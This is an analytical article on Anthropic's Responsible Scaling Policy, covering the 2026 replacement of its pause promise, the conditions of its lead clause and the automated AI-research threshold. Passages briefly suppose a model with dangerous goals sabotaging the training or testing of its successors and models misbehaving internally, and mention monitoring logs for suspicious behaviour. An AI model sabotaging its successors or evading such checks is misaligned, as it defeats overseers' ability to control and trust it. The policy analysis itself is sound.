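# Delaying frontier AI development when a developer leads the field: conditions and critiques

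## What did Anthropic promise about pausing before 2026, and why did it change the promise?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

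For almost two and a half years, Anthropic promised in its RSP that if its safeguards fell behind its models, it would pause training or hold back release until the safeguards caught up. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that promise with a narrower one, which requires it to delay mainly when it leads the field. Critics called this a broken promise. Whether they are right depends on what the earlier versions of the RSP committed Anthropic to.

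### If-then commitments and two kinds of delay

An if-then commitment requires a developer to have a particular safeguard in place if a model has a particular capability. In the post that announced the 2026 change, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model that knows enough biology to help someone create a dangerous weapon. Anthropic must then have stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. The commitment also needs a rule for when the capability arrives before the safeguard does, and in the early RSP that rule was to delay.

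A developer can delay by withholding a finished model from customers, or by stopping training so that the model doesn't become more capable. Withholding a model costs revenue, but the developer's staff can still use it, including to build the next one. Some of the danger also remains, because thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights and the model can misbehave inside the company. Stopping training addresses those dangers too, but it sets the developer back more because competitors keep training in the meantime.

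The argument about competitors depends on the distinction between absolute and marginal risk. In an invented example, developer A's model, with its safeguards on, would create a 2 percent chance per year of a mass poisoning if it were the only capable model in the world. That is its absolute risk, which doesn't depend on what other developers do. But if developer B already sells a model that is just as useful to poisoners, most people who would misuse A's model can use B's instead, so A's release raises the total chance from 2 percent to perhaps 2.2 percent. The extra 0.2 percentage points are the marginal risk of A's model. A would have to hold its model back if it had promised to keep absolute risk very low, but could release it if it went by marginal risk. B could use the same argument to justify releasing its own model, by pointing to A's.

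### What the old versions required

Anthropic (2023) based version 1.0 of the RSP on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Each level matched a set of dangerous capabilities with the containment measures Anthropic needed before training a model with those capabilities, and the deployment measures it needed before anyone used the model. Anthropic wrote that it would therefore "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures.

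Version 1.0 also described how a pause would happen. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) and every three months. It set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin before the level that concerned it. If a model triggered a test before the containment measures were in place, Anthropic would pause training and check for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its containment measures in place. If a model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, which suggests that it took the possibility seriously.

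Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, opens with a promise about absolute risk. Anthropic describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe, unless it has measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

Later in version 2.0, pausing was one of several remedies. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic did not yet have them, it would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance. If that failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights, though it expected to need such steps rarely. A separate rule covered new models in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If such a model was at least as capable as the one that required the safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented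 the ASL-3 Security Standard". That standard concerns theft of the weights, chiefly by criminals and other non-state attackers. According to a footnote, training could continue once Anthropic met it, even if the safeguards against misuse by customers were not ready, so training and release had separate conditions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the wording of the opening promise and the pause on training, but Anthropic had loosened some of the commitments around them. In version 2.1, of March 2025, it dropped its 2023 commitment to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In version 2.2, of May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, and said it had done so alone and at reasonable cost. Anthropic had left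 the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, but they pointed towards protection against state-backed thieves, which would be harder to achieve, so the promise might force a long pause at those levels.

### The exits in the old text

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, gave the company almost no room to relax its commitment because a competitor was careless. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it measured a model's danger against a baseline that left out other advanced AI systems. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic thus rejected in advance the marginal-risk argument, which holds that a model is acceptable if it adds little to the risk other models already pose.

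Version 1.0 made one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic had in mind a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help with the defence. It could then imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments and with as much public explanation as possible. An ordinary commercial rival with weaker safeguards does not fit that description.

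Thirteen months later, Anthropic made the exception much broader. A footnote to the paragraph on policy changes said that if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic had rejected this argument from marginal risk in version 1.0. If it did lower the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The footnote reappears unchanged in version 2.2. Williams and Freund describe the same change and conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were from then on conditional in principle.

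Such exits were part of the thinking behind RSPs from early on. METR, the non-profit that introduced the general idea of RSPs in 2023, suggested that developers include some flexibility in case others rushed ahead. A company that used this flexibility was to tell its employees, its board and the authorities openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Every version of Anthropic's policy also allowed its board of directors to change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate governance body, and Anthropic expected from the start to update the document as it learned more.

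### The change of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The old RSP had combined the two. Anthropic recommends the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following" them on its own. The new version moves protection against state-backed theft of model weights from Anthropic's own plans to these industry-wide recommendations, and keeps the ASL-3 safeguards already in place. It also adds publication requirements, including regular Risk Reports in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it.

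According to Williams and Freund, the old RSP started from a high level of safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors were lax, while the new one starts from a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but the table of contents of version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, still lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

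Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem: no company can control the total risk from AI alone, because that risk depends on every developer. The old RSP, Anthropic writes, committed it to reducing the risk from its own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". If one company paused while others trained and released models with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic says it did not yet face this dilemma in February 2026 but expected to, so it made the change as a precaution.

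Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company had not felt it made sense to make promises that bound only itself "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, supports the change for reasons somewhat different from the official one. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would take advantage of a pause by Anthropic, and he does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. In a standard collective action problem, everyone would stop if everyone else did, and a promise by one party can help persuade the others. If Karnofsky is right about the rivals, a lone pause would mostly give them time to catch up.

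Karnofsky puts more weight on how the old promise affected decisions inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the next thresholds within about two years. Those thresholds required security against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something just as slow. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore stop the company's work, while finding that it fell just short would let the work continue. Karnofsky reports enormous pressure to reach convenient conclusions about both the models' capabilities and the safeguards, though he does not think Anthropic gave in to it. Williams and Freund list the same perverse incentive among the justifications for the change. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence that this incentive operated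 at Anthropic comes from Karnofsky, who had argued for the new policy for about a year and names no threshold decision that came out wrong.

The last reason concerns governments. In 2023 Anthropic planned to put its own safeguards in place when a model crossed a threshold and to take the evidence to other companies and governments, which it hoped would then act too. Anthropic says this failed partly because it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished.

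The political response was also weak. Policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained no real traction at the federal level in the United States. Anthropic credits California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act with making developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but these measures don't make all developers stop development at the same point. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the old requirements at the highest safety levels. The research organisation RAND judges its own top security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its upper safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would betray the purpose of the policy.

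Karnofsky gives politics less weight as a trigger for the revision. In his view, the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by 2026, and the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws. This is somewhat at odds with the official account, which lists the political climate as one of three conditions that together made the old RSP unworkable.

### Was it a broken promise?

Critics argue that people believed the RSP's commitments because Anthropic wanted them to. They say an if-then commitment has value only if it holds when it becomes inconvenient, and that a company that can change what it promised to do whenever it likes has not committed to anything. They add that if Anthropic had meant "we will pause provided that others do", it could have written that. Some also say that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the RSP bound the company, and that people made career decisions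 based on this. Those conversations are hard for outsiders to check, and Karnofsky says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

His defence is that the RSP was a first attempt at a new kind of policy, that Anthropic was always free to revise it, and that Anthropic had said in the text from the start that it might do so if other developers did not take on similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it.

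The old text supports the critics on 2023 and Karnofsky on the period after October 2024, so the word "always" is too strong. Version 1.0 included the emergency exit and the power of amendment, but nothing in it suggests that Anthropic might relax its commitments because ordinary competitors were careless, and its footnote on other companies' models strongly suggests the opposite. From version 2.0 on, a footnote plainly warns of this possibility, though the opening lines don't mention it. Anthropic's own summary of the old policy in version 3.0, that it applied "without regard to" what other developers did, also leaves out the footnote and matches the critics' reading.

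In February 2026, Anthropic used its general power to amend the RSP to withdraw the promise before it had forced a pause. Anthropic did not rely on the footnote's exception, which covered a competitor at or near a threshold without adequate safeguards, and did not claim that any competitor met that description. The withdrawal did not breach the letter of the RSP, but a person who had relied on the 2023 version could still fairly object, because Anthropic had said that other companies' conduct would not count as an excuse.

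Some press coverage overstated what was lost. The Slashdot excerpt describes a pledge never to train a system unless Anthropic could "guarantee beforehand" that its safety measures were adequate. The old versions of the policy referred to acceptable levels of risk, and Anthropic judged what was acceptable. Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the change, but losing the pause commitment worries them less than it worries others, both because of the footnote and because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

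## What exactly does Anthropic's lead clause require?

When Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, it kept a narrower duty to delay. That duty is in a table in Appendix A of the RSP, which lists three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first row, headed "Anthropic in the lead", is the lead clause. The second row can also require delay if competitors have strong safety measures. The third is about adopting a competitor's better safeguard.

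The current wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replaced it by mid-November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found that the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was its August Risk Report.

### The conditions and the duty

The lead clause applies when Anthropic has developed, or will "imminently" develop, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". A model counts as highly capable here when Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated R&D threshold, the point at which AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

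Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in line with the safety measures it recommends to the whole industry. It will delay "AI development and deployment as needed" to reach that standard. The duty ends early if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Only the automated R&D threshold can trigger the lead clause. The RSP also has thresholds for models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. If a new model could substitute for one of the few experts able to design a novel biological weapon, but could not automate AI research, the lead clause would not require Anthropic to delay, however far ahead it was. Anthropic has other plans for such a model, including safeguards at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections, but those plans don't require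 a delay either.

The words "as needed" mean that the kind of delay required depends on where the argument is weak. If the only weak point is that customers could bypass the safeguards, Anthropic might satisfy the clause by delaying release, but if the weak point is theft of the weights or a model with dangerous goals, that would not be enough and Anthropic might have to stop training. The clause sets no minimum or maximum length for the delay. Because it also covers a model that Anthropic will imminently develop, the delay can begin before the model exists.

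Neither condition depends on the risk from models already in use. Anthropic could have to delay even if every model it has released is harmless, and might not have to if a released model is causing serious harm but falls below the threshold. A highly capable model can also pose little risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If the risk really is low, Anthropic should find the strong argument easier to make, but it would still have to make that argument.

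The capability condition may already hold. In a 10 November filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though it called this assessment uncertain. The lead clause covers future models only if they are imminent, and as Zinner points out, the filing doesn't identify the models or give a date. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

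### How the duty starts and ends

The clause requires more evidence to start the duty than to end it. The duty starts only if Anthropic has clear evidence about every competitor, so it doesn't apply if Anthropic is ahead but can't tell. Anthropic concedes in the introduction to Appendix A that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies and will then have to use its best judgement. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant. The clause sets no standard of evidence for that change of mind, and Anthropic doesn't have to show that any particular competitor has caught up.

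Suppose, for example, that Anthropic has a highly capable model and thinks it 70 percent likely that no competitor will have one within a year. That probably isn't clear evidence, so the duty wouldn't start. It would start if Anthropic were 95 percent sure. If a rumour about a rival's training run then lowered the figure to 40 percent, Anthropic would no longer believe it had a significant lead and could resume, even though a rumour isn't clear evidence.

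The asymmetry does help keep the duty in force in one situation. If the figure fell from 95 to 70 percent, Anthropic would no longer have clear evidence but would still believe it was well ahead. On a literal reading, it would have to keep delaying, even though 70 percent would not have been enough to trigger the duty.

The tests for starting and ending the duty also differ. The first is whether a competitor will soon cross the threshold, and the second is the size of Anthropic's lead. If "soon" meant within three months and a "significant" lead meant at least six, then with a rival five months behind, Anthropic's duty would start and immediately end.

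A delay can also use up the lead that justifies it. Suppose Anthropic leads by *L* months and regards *s* months as the smallest significant lead. If it stops training while its competitors continue at the same speed, its lead shrinks by a month every month, so the duty lasts at most *L* − *s* months. If the minimum is three months, a nine-month lead would give Anthropic six months to produce the strong argument, and a four-month lead would give it one. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, in Amodei's view, the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. A full stop in training would therefore probably be short.

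This limit is much looser if Anthropic delays only the release. Its staff could keep training and using better models internally, so the lead might not shrink at all. The clause could therefore delay a release for a long time, but it is unlikely to delay training for long unless competitors slow down too.

Once the duty has lapsed, Anthropic may go ahead without the strong argument. It could argue from marginal risk instead, but its board and the LTBT would have to approve the Risk Report if that argument played a major role in the decision.

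### The words that Anthropic leaves undefined

Anthropic doesn't define several words that determine how much the clause requires. "Imminently" could refer to a model that finishes training next week or to the next generation on the company's schedule. The broader reading would start the duty earlier.

If "soon" means within two years, Anthropic could almost never have clear evidence that no competitor will catch up, but if it means within a month, any developer with a modest lead might have it. Counting more developers as competitors also makes such evidence harder to get, because Anthropic must rule out each one. Anthropic doesn't say whether it would count a government project that sells nothing, or a company abroad that reveals little about its unreleased models. The larger a lead has to be before it is "significant", the sooner Anthropic can stop delaying.

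Anthropic is more exact elsewhere in the policy. It defines "at competitive costs", for AI replacing its researchers, as within a factor of five, and it gives a worked example of what doubling the rate of progress would mean. It describes the commitments in Appendix A as "necessarily high-level and limited". This is partly justified, since a three-month lead is worth more when models improve quickly, and a fixed number of months could soon be out of date. But Anthropic could have given a range, or an example of a lead it would count as significant. Currently, its Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes the judgement calls on what the policy means.

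### The other two commitments

The second row of Appendix A covers the case where the other leading developers are careful. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has developed a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then meet or exceed these competitors' overall level of risk reduction for its own highly capable models, as far as it can judge that level. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can meet that standard.

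This commitment can apply whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, level with them or behind them, and it contains no release for losing a lead. However, the condition refers to all competitors at or near the threshold, so a single one with poor safeguards is enough to stop the commitment from applying. If three rivals had excellent safeguards and a fourth had poor ones, Anthropic would not have to match the three.

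The commitment also depends on what Anthropic can find out. If a competitor kept excellent safeguards secret, Anthropic would lack strong evidence of them and would have no obligation under the clause. Anthropic hopes that other developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" that they prioritise safety, which outsiders can follow and check. If they do, it writes, commitments like these may help prevent an inadvertent "race to the bottom". Two developers with this same commitment could hold each other to a high standard once each had shown the other its safeguards. But if both started with weak safeguards, neither would have to improve, because neither would have evidence of a careful competitor.

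Anthropic calls the third row "general upleveling". It applies when a competitor has adopted a safeguard that reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly better than Anthropic's own equivalent. Anthropic must have strong evidence of this and must be able to do the same at comparable or lower cost or effort. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match or beat the competitor's performance, but will "not necessarily delay" while it does so.

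This commitment has no capability threshold, so it can apply to the models Anthropic sells today. If a rival developed a filter that blocked twice as many requests for help with biological weapons and cost no more to run, Anthropic would have to try to match it. The commitment doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic more than its rival. This could seriously limit its effect on security against state-backed thieves if the rival had built its systems around such security from the start and Anthropic had to rebuild its own.

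### Four cases

The table shows when Anthropic has a duty to delay, depending on its position and on whether it has a highly capable model.

| | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently | Anthropic has no such model in prospect |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead** | It must delay as needed until it has a strong argument, or no longer believes that its lead is significant. | It has no duty to delay. |
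| **A competitor is level or close behind** | It has no duty under the lead clause. It must delay to match its competitors only if all those at or near the threshold can make strong arguments. | It has no duty to delay. |

Before the threshold, the size of the lead makes no difference. Anthropic could be two years ahead of everyone and free to continue, because the lead clause concerns only one very advanced capability. The commitment to adopt better safeguards applies in all four cases but never requires a delay.

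The new policy differs most from the old promise in the bottom-left case. Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival both have models that can automate AI research, and Anthropic can't make a strong argument that its own model is safe. Anthropic may carry on, because the lead clause doesn't apply once a competitor has caught up, and the matching commitment doesn't apply when that competitor is careless. The result is usually the same if Anthropic can't tell how far its competitors have got, because both commitments apply only when it has good evidence.

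Anthropic still plans to take some measures in this case, regardless of what others do. They include ambitious security research, regular tests of how its models behave, and detailed logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would check for security threats and suspicious behaviour. These measures might reduce the danger considerably, but Anthropic doesn't have to show that they have contained it before continuing development.

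### How press summaries differ from the text

Short press accounts of the policy often change its meaning. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and replaced a fixed trigger with more flexible responses. This fairly describes what happened to the general promise, but a reader could conclude that Anthropic no longer has any duty to delay, when two of the three commitments in Appendix A still include one.

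In Anthropic's lead clause, the word "significant" describes the lead, not the risk. With such a lead, Anthropic needs a strong argument for safety before it goes ahead, so unclear evidence is a reason to delay. In some other summaries, Anthropic delays if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. That reverses the burden of proof, because Anthropic could then continue whenever the evidence was unclear.

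The lead clause is both looser and stricter than the common summary that Anthropic won't stop if a rival has released a comparable model. Even if a rival has released nothing, the duty to delay never starts if Anthropic lacks clear evidence that the rival won't soon develop a highly capable model. But a rival's model that matches Anthropic's current products and falls well short of the threshold doesn't free Anthropic from the clause. Even a rival past the threshold doesn't free Anthropic from all delay, because it must still match the caution of its competitors at that level if all of them are careful.

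### What version 3.1 added

Appendix A was already part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The changelog records one change to it since, in version 3.1 on 2 April. Anthropic added that the commitments don't prevent it from taking precautions in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer in cases the table doesn't cover.

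This sentence only commits Anthropic to consider pausing in a wider range of cases. If Anthropic were level with two rivals and found a flaw in its safeguards against biological weapons, it could briefly discuss a pause, decide against it and still have kept its word. The sentence doesn't specify what would trigger the discussion, what evidence would settle it or whether Anthropic would publish the outcome. In the changelog, Anthropic describes the addition more weakly, writing that it "may consider" pausing. On its policy page, it says that it was always free to pause and that the new wording doesn't significantly change the substance. The sentence is still useful to employees who want a pause, because they can cite it if someone claims that the policy limits pauses to the cases in the table.

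The lead clause depends on a threshold that Anthropic defines elsewhere in the policy. Anthropic revised that definition in April and again in July, which also changed when the clause applies, without any edit to Appendix A. The July version clarifies that AI doesn't meet the threshold if it only keeps progress steady when progress would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic could therefore lead the field and depend heavily on AI for its research, yet not be required to delay.

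Anthropic is free to pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does want the field to slow down, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The lead clause sets a much lower bar, under which the lack of a strong argument for safety is enough to require a delay.

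In November, Anthropic chose to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports that Amodei described this as a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety. The addition in version 3.1 leaves Anthropic free to make or cancel such a delay.

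## When is a model capable enough to trigger the clause?

The lead clause applies only to models past the automated R&D threshold. In the RSP, Anthropic describes this threshold broadly, as AI that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because current systems are good at it and their effect on it is easier to assess. Anthropic also reasons that faster AI research could, by itself, make the other dangers in the RSP develop very quickly.

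Either of two tests is enough to meet the threshold: full substitution for Anthropic's research staff, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

### Replacing the research staff

Full substitution means that Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, AI that did their jobs for up to $5 billion a year would qualify. Allowing some extra cost makes sense because a company with enough computing power can run more copies of an AI researcher, but it can't copy its staff.

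The test concerns what the models could do, so Anthropic could keep every employee and still cross the threshold. But the models must be able to replace everyone. If AI could do everything except choose which experiments to run, Anthropic would still need some of its scientists, so this would not be full substitution. According to Zinner, the system card Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November states that the model does not seem close to full substitution.

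### Doubling the pace of progress

Dramatic acceleration is harder to define. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling of the normal rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. A substantial part of the doubling must plausibly come from automated research, rather than from more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

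Anthropic defines double the rate as making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two. In its example, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a 9-fold annual gain that Anthropic calls the effective scaleup. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer progressing at double the rate would make an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain in one year would be twice as large as a 9-fold one but only about 1.3 times as fast, because these gains multiply.

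Anthropic also distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its results. In the example, half of the normal progress comes from computing power, which better researchers don't automatically increase. If computing power still grew 3-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3) for a combined 81-fold gain, which means algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its usual speed.

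Extra productivity also tends to have diminishing returns, because researchers share a limited number of computers for experiments and often find the easiest improvements first. If the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' productivity, doubling productivity would make algorithms improve about 4.7-fold a year instead of 3-fold. The total gain would be about 14-fold, or only 1.2 times the baseline rate, and reaching 81-fold would take nine times the productivity. The square root is an assumption, but the gap could easily be this large.

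Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI raises employees' productivity more than it speeds up model improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR, which collected these ratings through informal polls and interviews, estimated that the company's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before. But the employees may be overestimating their productivity gains. In a review of an earlier survey at Anthropic, METR (2026) warned that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

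### How the definition changed

Anthropic has used three definitions since February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean doubling either the rate of overall progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant overall progress and rewrote the definition in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). That version added full substitution as a separate test and replaced the historical baseline with an estimate of how fast progress would be without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, in July, kept that estimate and added another baseline.

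| Version | What progress must be twice as fast as | Whether the trend must lead to further acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February | AI progress in 2018–2024 | Not mentioned |
| 3.1, April | The rate expected without significant AI contributions to research | It "could" |
| 3.4, July | That expected rate, and also the fastest extended progress seen without such contributions | It "seems likely to" |

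Extended progress means progress over at least three generations of models, so one unusually good model doesn't raise the baseline.

The July version also settled how the test applies when AI is speeding up research but overall progress is constant or slowing. Suppose a developer's models have long gained 10 points a year on a capability index. New computing power then becomes scarce, which would slow progress to 4 points a year, but AI's help keeps it at 10. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, which satisfies the doubling test in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, progress would also have to reach 20 points a year, twice the earlier rate.

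Anthropic defends this ruling on the grounds that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that in turn build their own. If a slowdown from other causes keeps cancelling out the help from AI, there may be good reason to expect steady progress rather than an acceleration. The ruling also makes the threshold easier to check, because past progress is on record, while nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. If progress is no faster than before, safety researchers and governments also have as much time to prepare for each new model as they had in the past.

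However, the ruling makes the clause harder to trigger. If a developer handed most of its research to AI while progress stayed steady, its staff might understand less and less of how it builds its models. A model with dangerous goals would also have many chances to sabotage the training or testing of its successors. The slowdown that hides AI's contribution could also end suddenly. If new data centres opened in the example above, progress might jump from 10 points a year to 25 within months, after AI had already taken over much of the research.

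The timing of the change may also look suspicious, because it took effect on 8 July and METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. But the change at most postponed Anthropic's conclusion that it had met the threshold, which it announced in November with the stricter wording in force. Anthropic writes that the threshold has been hard to define, and its three definitions in five months support this.

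### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

The best public evidence on full substitution is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without any human in the loop. One step below full autonomy, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and was fully autonomous in none of the areas that Anthropic measured. This is strong evidence against full substitution in August.

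The index is much weaker evidence about the pace of progress. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Anthropic produces the index itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The rise since February is more informative than the exact percentage, because a constant bias would affect both months.

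Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, is one possible baseline for the pace of progress. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best scores rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. That is almost a doubling, but it doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. Because the index covers the whole industry, it also can't show whether Anthropic's own research accelerated.

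Epoch AI's finding also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. By 2025, the industry was progressing almost twice as fast as in the years before April 2024. But if the faster period counts as progress without significant AI contributions, version 3.4 requires a developer to double that faster rate, to about 3.8 times the old one.

The main evidence since then concerns Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August was the first to follow the July definition. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the report that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 came from causes other than AI, but thought that its models had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97,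 so close to 2 that a small change in method could determine whether the threshold was crossed. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by July.

Later estimates have mostly risen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi lists at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, then about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model, and then about 1.9 from METR in November. Part of the increase comes from including unreleased models. If only public models are counted, thezvi writes, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos models and otherwise progressed at the same rate.

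METR based its figure on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews. It compared progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024, so its baseline already includes the faster pace that Epoch AI found. According to The Indian Express, METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the acceleration in benchmark scores is 1.5 to 2.8, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up and its best guess that about 80 percent of it comes from AI.

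These central estimates fall slightly short of the threshold. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.18 times as fast as before. Anthropic would then be progressing only about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI, but version 3.4 also requires this ratio to reach 2. The upper part of METR's range would satisfy even this strict reading of the definition. The definition also lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects but has not yet reached, and that expectation is much easier to defend when the estimates keep rising. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already.

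METR's estimate is the strongest evidence available because an outside group produced it with unusual access. Even so, benchmark scores cover only work that is easy to measure, and a developer can inflate them by tuning its models to the tests. Outsiders also have difficulty checking how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

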